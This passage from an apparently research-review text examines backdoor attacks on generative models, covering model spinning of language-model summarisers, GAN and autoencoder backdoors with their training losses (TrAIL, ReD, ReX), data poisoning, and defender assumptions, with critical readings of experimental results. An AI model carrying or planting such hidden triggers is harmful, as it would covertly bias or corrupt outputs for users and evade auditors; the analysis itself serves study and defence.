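An attacker can choose a trigger, such as the name of a person or company, that a language model's users will want to include in their inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their version of this attack "model spinning". The backdoor in a spun summariser activates whenever somebody summarises news about the chosen person or company, even though the attacker did not write or alter the articles and controls nothing after the model's release.

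If triggers were this common in the digit generator, users would soon notice the devil's faces. A spun summary attracts less attention because it is still a plausible summary of its article. The robot attack in *From Prompt to Physical Action* also requires someone other than the attacker to supply a trigger phrase, but it outputs a malicious command, which people are more likely to notice once the robot carries it out.

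Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two ways to use a spun model. In a supply-chain attack, the victim installs the model or trains another model on its outputs, and they found in experiments that the spin can carry over to the new model. In a platform attack, the attacker runs the model and posts its outputs on social media. The attacker also controls the inputs and doesn't have to trick anyone into adopting the model. The victims are people who read the posts and never use the model themselves.

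The table shows how access and control combine. Except in the spinning and robot rows, it assumes triggers with zero probability under P_sample.

| Attacker | Access before release | Control after release | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with an accomplice inside the victim's company | Training procedure or finished model | All of the input | Any planted target, on demand |
| Supplier who can set some noise components | Training procedure or finished model | Part of the input | Targets, if those components are enough to make a trigger |
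| Supplier who predicted the seed | Training procedure or finished model | Knowledge of the seed | At least one target, at a predictable draw |
| Supplier with no further influence | Training procedure or finished model | None | Practically no targets, but possible damage if the backdoor becomes known |
| Model spinner, in the supply-chain attack of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Training data, training procedure or an upstream model | None; users supply the trigger | Biased text about the chosen subject |
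| Adapter supplier in *From Prompt to Physical Action* | Fine-tuning only | None; the phrase comes from someone else | Malicious robot commands |

### Targets outside and inside the normal data

When a target lies outside the normal data, like hate speech among nursery rhymes, one output can be enough to expose the attack.

Biased samples are different because each one could have come from a clean model. For example, a hypothetical generator of job applicants' records should describe women in half of them, but does so in only 30% when given a trigger. An auditor who knew the triggers could detect this difference with about a hundred records. If the auditor did not know them and one in a hundred ordinary inputs was a trigger, the overall share of women would fall only from 50% to 49.8%. It would take about 250,000 records for this gap to reach twice the standard error (the typical size of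 chance variation).

Real personal data in supposedly anonymised output also overlaps with the normal data, but in this case a single record can do harm. Such a record looks like any other, and only someone who can match it to a real person would know anything is wrong.

### What harm can a backdoor do?

The most direct harm is an unwanted output, such as an offensive picture shown to a customer. For this harm to occur, a trigger must reach the model.

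Rawat and colleagues also worry about synthetic training data. Companies use generators to make extra examples for training other models, and a target among those examples could contaminate everything built on them. In the worst case, they argue, a company would have to scrap its applications unless it could guarantee that no target had appeared.

Contamination by chance can be extremely unlikely. In one numerical example, a generator produces abnormal outputs only when all 128 components of its noise are positive. That happens about once in 2^128 draws, or 3 × 10^38, so a dataset of a billion images would almost certainly contain no abnormal outputs. But a real victim would not know this probability and could not rule out that an insider had chosen some of the inputs. If the company kept the generated data, it could at least search it.

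Their most unusual claim is that "the sheer possibility" of such outputs can damage the victim even if no trigger is ever used. They expect that a chief compliance officer who learned what the generator could produce would shut it down immediately, especially if the targets were offensive or illegal, but they give no example of this happening. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) similarly argues that backdoors would erode trust in websites that share image-model adapters, but in that scenario users do activate the backdoor.

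The claim is most convincing for a generator with a narrow purpose. A company could hardly explain why its model of cartoon dinosaurs reproduces an illegal photograph when given a particular noise vector. But a clean model can also produce unwanted images if someone manipulates it enough. The part of StyleGAN that draws the picture takes 18 vectors of 512 numbers each, which are normally identical. Setting them separately can make the untampered network draw many things other than faces, and Rawat and colleagues obtained a rough stop sign this way. A rule against every model that could produce a bad image under some internal setting would therefore exclude the original StyleGAN, so the rule would have to cover only the inputs that the model is meant to accept.

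Even this narrower rule does not separate planted backdoors from accidental faults. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that an attacker can exploit much like planted triggers. Many general-purpose image and language models can also produce offensive material when a user asks for it, so a backdoor may add little to what they can produce. The greater concern is that a backdoor can make them produce such material when nobody asked for it.

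Reputational damage also requires someone to learn of the backdoor, so an attacker who wants it must eventually give up the secrecy that O2 protects or wait for an investigator to discover the backdoor. The claim is plausible for specialised generators with shocking targets, but it is a weak general reason to fear backdoors that never activate.

### What does the defender have?

Rawat and colleagues assume that the defender has full access to the generator's structure and weights. The defender may also have some of the training data and some knowledge of the targets, such as a few examples or typical features. But the defender knows nothing about the triggers in advance and cannot train a replacement from scratch.

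This threat model requires customers to have access to the model's weights. If they could only send inputs and receive outputs, the supplier could use a clean generator for ordinary inputs and switch to a second one for triggers. Testing ordinary outputs would never reveal the second generator, but customers with the full model could see it.

These assumptions fit downloaded models fairly well. Reese and colleagues' programme likewise concentrated on inspecting finished models, because organisations often cannot see how a supplier trained them. Training data are harder to obtain, as the fall in disclosure on Hugging Face shows. The assumptions do not fit closed models, which customers use over the internet without seeing the weights. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of all model usage.

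Assuming that the defender knows the targets is also demanding when the family is open-ended. A company can list some kinds of image it would not want to see, but it may not think of a slight bias in otherwise normal records. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume almost the reverse for spun language models. Their defender can only query the model but starts with a list of candidate triggers, such as the names of politicians or companies that someone might want to promote.

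## How have such backdoors been built into GANs and autoencoders?

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in both autoencoders and GANs. Ahmed Salem also led the earlier work on random trigger patches in classifiers, and in both papers the attacker controls the training procedure.

### An autoencoder that inverts its input

Like a VAE, an autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it is usually used to reconstruct the image a user gives it. In fraud detection, an autoencoder trained on ordinary records reconstructs unusual ones badly, so a large error is a warning sign. An attacker who controls the reconstruction could evade detection.

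The trigger is a small coloured square in a corner of the image. On clean images, training penalises the difference between the image x and its reconstruction x′, written L(x, x′). On some batches, the attacker adds the square and instead penalises the difference between the reconstruction and a target image x_t, written L(x_t, x′). Depending on the version of the attack, x_t is either one fixed picture or the inverse of the input, with light and dark exchanged.

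The second version has an open-ended family of targets, because every image has its own inverse and the attacker specifies all the targets with one rule. Salem and colleagues tested the network on images it had not seen in training, so it could not have succeeded by memorising pairs of inputs and targets.

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, the backdoored autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.0031 on clean images, about 0.0004 more than a clean autoencoder. Its error on triggered images, measured against the correct inverse, was slightly higher at 0.0036. The error on triggered images was 0.0027 for MNIST and 0.0107 for CIFAR-10, and on both datasets the error on clean images rose by less than 0.001. When the target was a single fixed picture, the error on triggered images was practically zero.

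These results are good, but the rule is easy to learn. An inverted image contains the same information as the original, so the network can process both in much the same way and swap light and dark at the end. The experiment shows that a simple rule can define an enormous family of targets.

To produce a fixed target, the network must discard all information about the input, and it may not do so completely. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders for point clouds, which represent three-dimensional objects as sets of points. When they simply paired triggered objects with one target shape in training, traces of the original object often leaked into the output, and how much leaked depended on the trigger. On one dataset, a small added cluster of points gave outputs closer to the target than ordinary reconstructions were to their inputs, but a trigger that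 deformed the whole object gave an error nearly four times that of ordinary reconstruction. They reduced the leakage by suppressing information about the original object in the latent space, though the error with the deforming trigger remained large. They also point out that the 2020 experiments used only the simplest kind of trigger, so the near-perfect scores on images may not carry over to other triggers.

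### A GAN with a second discriminator

A GAN's input is a noise vector, not an image that an attacker could add a square to, so Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the vector. They set one component to a value that users would almost never sample and left the others random. Infinitely many vectors contain this trigger, and each can produce a different target.

To teach the generator what to do with them, they added a second discriminator. The usual one, D, compares real images from the normal data with the generator's outputs on ordinary noise z. The new one, D_bd, compares real images from the target distribution with the outputs on triggered noise z_bd. The generator tries to fool both by maximising

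½ E[log D(G*(z))] + ½ E[log D_bd(G*(z_bd))],

where E stands for an average over noise vectors and each discriminator's output is its estimate of the probability that an image is real.

The first half of this sum promotes stealth (O2) and the second promotes target fidelity (O1). D_bd evaluates whether the triggered outputs look like draws from the target distribution, regardless of which trigger produced which image. The attacker therefore needs a collection of target images but does not have to pair them with triggers.

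In the main experiments, the targets were subsets of the normal data: the digits 0 to 4 for MNIST, cars, birds and planes for CIFAR-10, and women's faces for CelebA. Given ordinary noise, the backdoored GANs had FIDs of 4.4, 8.7 and 5.5. The MNIST score was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's, and the other two were 1–2% better. Given triggered noise, the backdoored GANs had higher FIDs than clean GANs generating the same classes, but the scores were still comparable.

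A clean generator for the full dataset can already produce all of these targets. The backdoor changes only how often each kind of image appears. That would suit an attacker who wants biased data, but it is a weak test of whether a generator can hide content that a clean one could not produce. FID is also a lenient measure here, because it compares whole batches and an occasional 7 among the digits 0 to 4 would hardly affect it.

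In a more demanding experiment, Salem and colleagues trained a GAN to generate CIFAR-10's colour photographs from ordinary noise and MNIST's handwritten digits from triggered noise. The FID was 8.7 on ordinary noise and 4.6 on triggered noise, respectively 1.6% and about 3.4% worse than for a clean GAN. The same weights had learned two unrelated distributions with little loss of quality in either. This was the only pair of unrelated datasets they tried.

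### Why poisoned data falls short

In *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in models that transform one image or text into another. This was a year before the attack that Salem and colleagues describe as the first on autoencoders and GANs in which the attacker controls the output. One backdoored model was a network, trained with a discriminator, that removes raindrops from photographs taken by a car's camera. When a photograph contained both a cartoon pattern and a red traffic light, the cleaned version showed a green light. Another model, used for translation, turned the English word "trillion" into the German for "millions", but only when the number before it was 2. On ordinary inputs, the quality of the backdoored models fell by less than 2% on every measure.

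The traffic-light backdoor has an open-ended family of targets, because the rest of each picture still depends on the input. Ding and colleagues created it by altering only the training data. This works because the model learns from pairs of inputs and outputs, so one poisoned pair can contain both the trigger and the target.

The training set of an ordinary GAN contains only outputs, and the training procedure draws the noise vectors itself. So an attacker can add target images to the set but cannot specify which noise vectors should produce them.

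Rawat and colleagues calculate that if the training set contains n normal images and p targets, a perfectly trained generator learns the mixture, and a fraction p/(p + n) of its outputs on ordinary noise are targets. In their experiments, targets had to make up at least a tenth of the data before the generator reproduced them reasonably well. In theory, at least one in ten of the images a user generated would then be a target. Training also became unstable.

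Poisoning can also wreck a GAN without planting any target. In *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2022) simulated four institutions that jointly trained a generator of skin images. Each institution kept its images and discriminator private and shared only its generator. One malicious institution pasted a small patch of random colours onto all its images. Its discriminator soon recognised real images by the patch alone and stopped giving the generator useful feedback. This ruined the shared generator's images, raising its FID from 121.8 to 393.9 (higher is worse).

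Jin and Li intended this damage and call it a backdoor attack. But the generator has no secret input that produces a chosen output, and anyone who uses it will notice the damage, so it meets neither O1 nor O2.

### A separate path through the network

An attacker who can edit a finished model has an even simpler option, which is to put two generators in one file. With G as a clean generator and G_target as a generator of targets, Rawat and colleagues write the combination as

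G*(z) = G(z) if z is not in the support of P_trigger, and G*(z) = G_target(z) if it is.

The toy generator with triggers on the vertical axis has this form. If G and G_target are both perfect, the combination satisfies O1 and O2 perfectly, for both finite and infinite families. Because its output jumps, it avoids the difficulty that continuous generators have near their triggers. The attacker also does not need the original training data.

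Its weakness is that customers who have the full model can see the switch, because an ordinary image generator passes every input through the same sequence of layers.

### One loss for stealth and fidelity

Rawat and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would sit in the weights of a normal-looking generator. Their solution is a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, with one term for each of the attacker's aims:

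L_adv(θ*; λ) = L_stealth(θ*) + λ · L_fidelity(θ*).

Here θ* stands for the weights of the backdoored generator, and λ is a positive number that sets how much fidelity counts relative to stealth. The fidelity term is

L_fidelity(θ*) = E[‖G*(Z*; θ*) − ρ(Z*)‖²], with Z* drawn from P_trigger.

Here ρ again assigns each trigger its target. When there is one trigger and one target, the term reduces to the target distortion.

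Averaging over triggers lets one formula cover infinite families. Training approximates this average with the mean over a batch of randomly drawn triggers, just as ordinary GAN training uses batches of random noise. The attacker doesn't need to list every trigger, only to sample triggers and compute ρ for each one. The generator must then behave correctly on triggers that fall between those sampled in training.

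Rawat and colleagues use two versions of ρ for infinite families of triggers. One is constant, so all the triggers lead to the devil's face. The other gives different triggers different pictures of clothing. To construct it, they first trained a separate GAN on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of garments, with the shades inverted. The triggers are again the vectors with 50 zero components. For each trigger, ρ passes the other 50 components to the clothing GAN, and the resulting picture is the target. This ρ is itself a neural network, and the attack trains the digit generator to imitate it on triggers.

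The toy example shows how this pairing affects the fidelity loss. There, ρ maps the trigger (0, z₂) to the target 2 + Φ(z₂). Suppose training instead produces a generator that outputs 3 − Φ(z₂). Its outputs are also spread evenly between 2 and 3, so it satisfies O1 perfectly, but its fidelity loss is 1/3 because nearly every trigger gives the wrong target. A generator that outputs 2.5 on every trigger has a loss of only 1/12, although it produces a single target instead of the whole family.

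A small fidelity loss does not guarantee variety. When a network cannot closely follow ρ, the attacker's mapping from triggers to targets, minimizing squared error pushes it towards an average of the possible targets, which for pictures is usually a blur. This is a good reason to check a backdoored generator's triggered outputs with FID as well. Training the network to follow ρ is more demanding than using the second discriminator of Salem and colleagues, which accepts any pairing of trigger and target, but it lets the attacker know in advance which target each trigger will produce.

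*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) backdoors a system that sends images over a radio link, also by minimising a main-task loss and a backdoor loss together. The trigger is a condition of the radio channel instead of a pattern in the image, and the target is one fixed image.

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks* (Ong, Chan and colleagues, 2021) puts this kind of backdoor to a legitimate use, helping owners prove that somebody copied their GAN. It turns any noise vector z into a trigger f(z) by fixing some of its components. The target is the picture G(z) with the owner's logo pasted onto it. The training loss is the generator's ordinary loss plus λ(1 − SSIM), where SSIM (structural similarity) measures how closely the output for f(z) resembles the target and equals 1 when the two images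 are identical.

Both families are open-ended here, since every noise vector has a triggered version and every picture has a version with a logo. But the pairing of triggers with targets is not quite a function like ρ, because two noise vectors that differ only in the fixed components become the same trigger but have different pictures. The generator cannot match both, but this hardly matters to the owner, who only needs to recognise the logo.

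On CIFAR-10, the logo's similarity score averaged 0.97, and the FID on ordinary noise was 26.3, compared with 26.5 for an unprotected GAN. Making λ a hundred times larger raised the logo's score from 0.93 to 0.98 but worsened the FID from 25.9 to 47.4. Training failed, with FIDs above 270, when the fixed components were set to the most typical value of ordinary noise. Ong and colleagues attribute this to confusion between trigger inputs and ordinary noise, as one would expect of a continuous generator.

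### TrAIL, ReD and ReX

Rawat and colleagues propose three ways to use their loss. All three have the same fidelity term but differ in how they define stealth and which weights they train.

TrAIL, short for "training with adversarial loss", trains the generator from scratch. It uses the model's ordinary training loss as the stealth term and adds a penalty for missing the targets. For a GAN, the ordinary loss is E[log(1 − D(G*(Z)))], which falls as the generator gets better at fooling the discriminator. For a VAE, TrAIL uses the standard VAE loss.

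This makes TrAIL more general than the method of Salem and colleagues, which requires a discriminator and therefore works only for GANs. Rawat and colleagues also criticize the earlier method because it requires careful coordination of two discriminators and has no adjustable weight like λ. They class it as an advanced form of data poisoning, but this description is loose because the method changes the training procedure as well as the data. Salem and colleagues' method has one advantage for an attacker with an infinite target family, who needs only a collection of example targets and doesn't have to construct ρ.

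ReD, or "retraining with distillation", starts from a finished clean generator G. Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs, and here the backdoored generator learns to imitate the clean one on ordinary noise. The stealth term is

L_stealth(θ*) = E[‖G*(Z; θ*) − G(Z)‖²], with Z drawn from P_sample.

This term is the expected distortion, so ReD directly minimises one of the quantities researchers use to measure stealth. If G* starts as a copy of G, the term is zero at first, and training has to add the targets while keeping it small.

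ReD needs no training images, because the attacker can draw any amount of noise and run G on it to get the correct outputs. It is also stricter than O2, because it penalises any change to an individual output, even if the overall distribution stays the same. But if G's outputs do not quite follow P_data, even a perfect copy of G will not satisfy O2.

ReX, or "retraining with expansion", uses the same loss as ReD, but the attacker freezes all the original weights, adds units to some of the network's layers, and trains only the new units. Within the enlarged part, the old and new units receive the same input but do not exchange information. Both then feed into the layer where their paths rejoin. If the new units contribute nothing on ordinary noise, the model produces exactly the same outputs as the clean generator.

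This resembles the separate path, but ReX has no switch. It always adds the old and new contributions together using normal network operations, so the new units have to learn when to have an effect. On triggers, the frozen units still contribute towards a digit, and the new units must cancel it as well as draw the garment. This is harder than what a separate generator would have to do, and Rawat and colleagues suggest that it is why ReX matched the clothing distribution less closely than ReD did. The block of zeros between old and new weights can also reveal ReX to somebody who examines the weights.

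The table shows what an attacker needs for each method. It follows Rawat and colleagues' comparison of access but adds what the attacker must have to specify the targets.

| Method | Access to the victim's generator or its training | What specifies the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data and the usual training procedure | Example targets, with no link to triggers |
| Separate path | A finished generator | A second generator and a switch |
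| Second discriminator, by Salem and colleagues | Training data and full control of GAN training | Example targets |
| TrAIL | Training data and control of the training loss | ρ |
| ReD | A finished generator | ρ |
| ReX | A finished generator | ρ |

ReD and ReX retrain a finished generator, so the attacker doesn't have to train one on the normal data from scratch. They are easiest to use with a single target, because ρ is then just one picture. For an open-ended family of targets, the attacker must also find or train a network that can produce them. In the clothing experiment, this meant training a complete GAN before attacking the digit generator. That was easy with small pictures of clothes, but a varied family of high-resolution images could require a second model that takes as much computation to train as the one under attack.

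## What did the case studies on GANs find?

Rawat and colleagues began with the single-trigger devil's-face attack. The results set a scale for the attacks with infinite families.

### One trigger and one image

The case studies tested attacks on three generators: a GAN and a VAE trained on MNIST, and a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The results for each method are averages over five separate backdoors, each with a trigger drawn at random from the ordinary sampling distribution. The case studies also tested the second-discriminator method of Salem and colleagues on both GANs. Expected distortion is reported only for ReD and ReX, because the other two methods train a new generator that has no clean counterpart.

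| Method | MNIST: target distortion | MNIST: FID | MNIST: expected distortion | CIFAR-10: target distortion | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean GAN | – | 7.68 | 0 | – | 51.43 | 0 |
| Second discriminator | 0.143 | 9.71 | – | 1.023 | 54.31 | – |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | – | 2.261 | 53.56 | – |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 0.110 | 0.003 | 51.52 | 1.313 |
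| ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 51.63 | 0.003 |

The distortions are sums of squared differences over the 784 pixels of a digit image, so dividing by 784 and taking the square root gives the typical error of one pixel. Pixel values apparently run from −1 to 1, because the paper reports distances above 1,800, and no two images could be more than 784 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical error is about 1% of the range from black to white for ReX's target distortion of 0.407, and under 0.2% for ReD's 0.008. The clean GAN's best imitation of the devil's face, at a squared distance of 821, was off by about half the range.

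The attacks also worked on the VAE, so even a small generator could store at least one hidden image. The VAE has 195,000 weights, less than a tenth of the digit GAN's 2.3 million. Target distortion was 0.04 with ReD, 0.51 with ReX and 2.0 with TrAIL, and no attack raised the FID more than 0.7 above its clean value of 35.8.

The table's value for ReX's expected distortion on MNIST, 0.005, is doubtful. It comes from the paper's comparison of attack methods, but a separate table comparing trigger positions lists 0.0839 for what seem to be the same generators, since their target distortion and FID match. Rawat and colleagues do not explain the difference. With either value, the digits barely changed, but the larger is about 17 times the smaller, which affects any comparison with the infinite families.

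Rawat and colleagues compared random triggers with one at the exact centre of the sampling distribution and one far outside the region from which users draw. ReD and ReX reproduced the target well from all three. TrAIL failed at the centre, where the digit GAN's FID rose to 277.5. On CIFAR-10, its target distortion there was 257, hardly better than the 263 achieved by searching the clean GAN's latent space. The researchers could not find a value of λ that gave TrAIL reasonable fidelity and stealth with the trigger at the centre or far outside.

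### Infinitely many triggers for one image

In the first infinite-family experiment, the triggers were all the noise vectors whose first 50 components are zero, and the attack was meant to make them all produce the devil's face. These vectors form a flat, 50-dimensional subspace through the centre of the 100-dimensional latent space. Rawat and colleagues tested only ReD and ReX, both on the MNIST GAN.

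With ReD, the target distortion averaged 7.834 over the triggers and the expected distortion was 1.716. With ReX, they were 22.703 and 0.487. A typical pixel of the devil's face was off by about 5% of the brightness range with ReD and 8.5% with ReX, while a typical pixel of an ordinary digit changed by about 2.3% with ReD and 1.2% with ReX.

The target distortion was about a thousand times larger for ReD than in the single-trigger attack, and 56 times larger for ReX. These ratios are large mainly because the single-trigger errors were tiny. Even a target distortion of 22.703 is less than 3% of the squared distance between the devil's face and the clean GAN's best imitation of it, so the attack clearly taught the network to draw the icon. The expected distortion grew about 16-fold for ReD and either 97-fold or 6-fold for ReX, depending on which of the two published baselines one uses.

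Rawat and colleagues conclude that both methods "still achieve high stealth and fidelity", with higher distortions than before. This is fair for the averages, but they do not report how much the results varied between triggers. A small share of triggers could produce a badly drawn face without much effect on the average. They also do not report tests with other families of triggers.

The case studies do not explain why the errors grew, but the geometry suggests two reasons. First, the triggers lie closer to ordinary inputs. An ordinary noise vector is typically about 14 (the square root of 200) away from a single randomly drawn trigger. Its distance to the nearest point of the subspace depends only on the first 50 components and is typically about 7 (the square root of 50). A continuous generator must then change from a digit to a devil's face over about half the distance.

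Second, the 50 random components of a trigger must not affect the output. In the clean generator, they help determine which digit appears and how it looks, so the attack has to suppress their influence when the input is a trigger and preserve it for all other inputs. Yang and colleagues ran into a similar problem in autoencoders for point clouds, where traces of the input leaked into a target that was supposed to be fixed.

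Ordinary users would still practically never draw an input near these triggers. Fewer than one draw in 10^32 lands within a distance of 1 of the subspace, because the first 50 components would all have to be close to zero at once.

### Infinitely many triggers for a whole distribution

The second experiment kept the same triggers but replaced the devil's face with the inverted Fashion-MNIST garments. The reference generator was the clothing GAN ρ, which assigned a garment to each trigger.

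No single target image exists here, so they measured fidelity with FID. They generated 60,000 pictures from triggers and compared them with the inverted clothing dataset. The reference generator scored 0.412, which they treat as the gold standard. ReD scored 0.974 and ReX 3.665. None of these scores is comparable with the digit GAN's FID of 7.68, because all three use clothing as the reference.

ReD therefore came fairly close to the reference generator, although its FID was more than twice as high. ReX's FID was almost nine times as high as the reference's. Both scores are evidence for O1, which does not depend on which trigger produces which garment. The training loss also rewarded the pairing set by ρ, but the paper does not report how well the networks learned it, so it remains uncertain whether an attacker could reliably produce a particular garment by choosing its trigger.

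On ordinary noise, the expected distortion was 17.331 for ReD and 0.855 for ReX. Compared with the results for one target image, this was ten times as high for ReD and less than twice as high for ReX. A typical digit pixel changed by about 7% of the brightness range with ReD and 1.7% with ReX.

Rawat and colleagues describe both methods as highly stealthy. The ReX result supports this description. The ReD average of 17.331 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that every digit changed slightly or that one in fifty changed by about 870 and the rest not at all. A user without the clean generator would not notice the first kind of change, but might notice the second if the altered images no longer looked like digits. An FID for the digits would have helped distinguish these cases, but the paper reports none for either infinite-family experiment.

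### Fidelity against stealth

In both experiments, ReD reproduced the targets more accurately and ReX disturbed the digits less. Rawat and colleagues attribute ReX's lower fidelity on clothing to its design, in which the new units must also cancel the digit. They did not test this explanation, for example by varying the number of added units.

Their explanation covers only fidelity, but the same design probably also explains ReX's better stealth. ReX leaves the original weights unchanged, so ordinary outputs change only if the new units activate when they should not. ReD retrains the weights that draw the digits, so every adjustment that improves the clothing can also disturb a digit. The more the network has to learn, the more adjustments it needs. This fits the results, in which ReD's expected distortion grows from 0.110 for one trigger and one image to 1.716 for many triggers and 17.331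 for many targets.

An attacker can also trade fidelity against stealth within one method by changing λ. In the single-trigger tests, a larger λ lowered the target distortion and raised the expected distortion, as expected from the loss function. The effect was modest, and the attacks worked over a wide range of λ values. Rawat and colleagues attribute this to the digit GAN's large number of weights and expect that a much smaller generator would need more careful tuning.

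They did not repeat this comparison for infinite families, where they tested both methods at only one λ, the same for both. A different λ might have narrowed the gap between ReD and ReX, so we cannot conclude from these results that ReD is inherently the more faithful method.

In the single-trigger tests on CIFAR-10, ReX's target distortion was nearly equal to ReD's, and its expected distortion was over 400 times lower. The network had to learn only one picture in these tests, which suggests that ReX loses fidelity when the backdoor is complicated. But ReX was also less accurate than ReD with a single picture on MNIST, so the complexity of the target cannot be the whole explanation.

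### A piano generator

Rawat and colleagues then attacked two larger models that other researchers had trained. One was WaveGAN, which generates raw sound waves and has freely available trained versions for speech, birdsong, drums and piano music. Rawat and colleagues chose a version that produces one-second excerpts in the style of Bach, each a list of 16,384 numbers. They used ten noise vectors as triggers, all with the same target, a one-second drum sound.

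A filter at the end of the network at first made the backdoor hard to train. With a workaround, ReD and ReX reproduced the drum sound about equally well. Their target distortions were 0.4301 and 0.4207, respectively, which are tiny for a sound represented by 16,384 numbers.

The effect on the piano music was very different. The expected distortion was 1.4 with ReX and 3,028.9 with ReD. ReD's value works out to a typical change of 0.43 in each number in the excerpt. Rawat and colleagues do not give the scale of the sound wave, but if it runs from −1 to 1, as digital audio often does, this change could be comparable in size to the music signal itself.

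However, squared distance doesn't reliably reflect what people hear. Delaying a sound by a fraction of a millisecond can change every number in the list and make no audible difference. The paper reports no listening test or other measure of the music's quality, so ReD's stealth on WaveGAN is unproven. ReX's low distortion is much better evidence of stealth, because two waves that are nearly identical number by number will sound nearly identical.

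### A face generator

StyleGAN was the largest model they attacked, with 26.2 million weights. Its mapping network turns the noise into a vector of 512 numbers, and StyleGAN feeds 18 copies of this vector to the synthesis network, which generates the face. The trigger was one noise vector sampled from the ordinary noise distribution, and the target was a photograph of a stop sign.

Rawat and colleagues started from the 18 separate vectors they had found by searching for a stop sign. The picture made from these vectors had visible flaws in the middle of the sign and at the bottom of the background. The team then used ReX to train a new layer to replace the copying step. This layer supplies the 18 stop-sign vectors when given the trigger and should still supply 18 copies for other noise. It added 4.7 million weights, about 18% of the original number.

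The search and the retraining together took less than a day. The backdoored model's stop sign was no worse than the one from the search, so its flaws came from the search, not from planting the backdoor. Across 10,000 ordinary noise vectors, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. If this is a percentage of the full brightness range, it equals about five steps on the usual scale of 256. This figure averages absolute changes, so it can't be compared with the other models' expected distortions, which average squared changes. The paper gives no FID for the backdoored StyleGAN.

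Rawat and colleagues also generated pictures from noise vectors closer and closer to the trigger. The output changed abruptly from a face to a stop sign, and they saw the same pattern around single triggers in the digit GAN. A continuous generator has to change this abruptly to hide a target among ordinary inputs.

The StyleGAN attack only made one noise vector lead to inputs that already produced a stop sign, so the synthesis network didn't have to learn to generate anything new. In the clothing experiment, the digit generator had to learn to generate garments. The StyleGAN result is good evidence that tampering with a large model can take little effort, but it provides little evidence about whether a large model can learn an unrelated family of images without visible damage.

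### Infinite families and large models

Rawat and colleagues tested infinite families of triggers and targets separately from large models, though readers could easily miss this in the paper's summary that the attacks work for "complex triggers or targets, and for large-scale models".

| Generator | Numbers in one output | Triggers | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST GAN | 784 | A 50-dimensional family | One image, or a distribution of clothing |
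| WaveGAN | 16,384 | Ten | One drum sound |
| StyleGAN | About 3.1 million | One | One stop sign |

They also overstate the clothing experiment when they call it strong evidence that attackers can embed "complex target distributions in state-of-the-art generators". The generator in that experiment draws greyscale digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and the garments have the same format. A StyleGAN picture contains about 4,000 times as many values, and the digit results can't show how much fidelity or stealth a large model would lose if it had to learn a whole family of such pictures.

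Work by Salem and colleagues narrows this gap slightly. Their GAN normally generated CIFAR-10 photographs but produced MNIST digits when triggered. The photographs were more varied, but they were still only 32 by 32 pixels, and the target digits were simpler than the normal images.

Ong and colleagues used larger images. They designed a logo backdoor for GANs that start from noise, and adapted it to SRGAN, which sharpens low-resolution photographs, and CycleGAN, which converts one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. For these two models, the trigger is an input picture with a patch of random noise on it, and the target is the model's normal output with the owner's logo added. Any picture can carry the patch, so the families of triggers and targets are both open-ended. But each target differs from a normal output only by the logo, so the network learns one small addition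 rather than a second distribution of images.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Rawat and colleagues released notebooks that demonstrate their attacks on models such as StyleGAN and WaveGAN, which makes the larger cases easier for others to check. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the two infinite-family experiments.

The closest follow-up is by Wang and Cheng (2025), who argue in *Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks* that most backdoors in generative models share one formula, the ordinary training loss plus λ times a backdoor loss. They fit Rawat and colleagues' fidelity loss, Salem and colleagues' second discriminator, and several attacks on diffusion models into this formula. In their experiments, they reran Ong and colleagues' published code, so their results do not test ReD or ReX.

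Their triggers for noise-based GANs do form an infinite family. To make a trigger, they apply Φ, the function from the toy example, to every component of an ordinary noise vector, so that every component of the trigger lies between 0 and 1. Unlike vectors from the 50-dimensional subspace, these triggers can come up by chance in ordinary use, but with 100 components this would happen less than once in 10^46 draws.

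Wang and Cheng report that the backdoor lowered the FID from 25.8 to 22.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 73.3 to 68.2 on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Training took about 25% longer. For SRGAN and CycleGAN, the quality of ordinary outputs hardly changed, and training took 20% and 14% longer.

Wang and Cheng interpret the lower FIDs as a sign that the backdoor improves the generator, but the evidence is weak. They give one score for each model, without repeated runs, and in the original experiments of Ong and colleagues the FID on CIFAR-10 was almost the same with and without the logo. The CIFAR-10 GANs that Rawat and colleagues backdoored all had slightly worse FIDs than the clean one. Wang and Cheng's description of their set-up also mentions randomly assigned image labels and a loss function for classifiers, neither of which fits the GANs they test, so it is hard to tell exactly what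 they ran.

More importantly for open-ended families, the case studies give no score for the outputs on triggers. They report only that the planted patterns were clearly visible, even after further training on the ordinary loss alone. This supports the claim that a GAN can learn a hidden task alongside its normal one, but it does not measure how accurately the GAN reproduces a family of targets.

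## How do open-ended backdoors work in diffusion models?

A GAN turns noise into an image in one pass, so an attacker can train it by comparing its output on a trigger with the desired target. A diffusion model's network, by contrast, only estimates the noise in a partly noisy image, and a sampling program calls it repeatedly until a clean image remains.

Training starts from the other end. It takes a training image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

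x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

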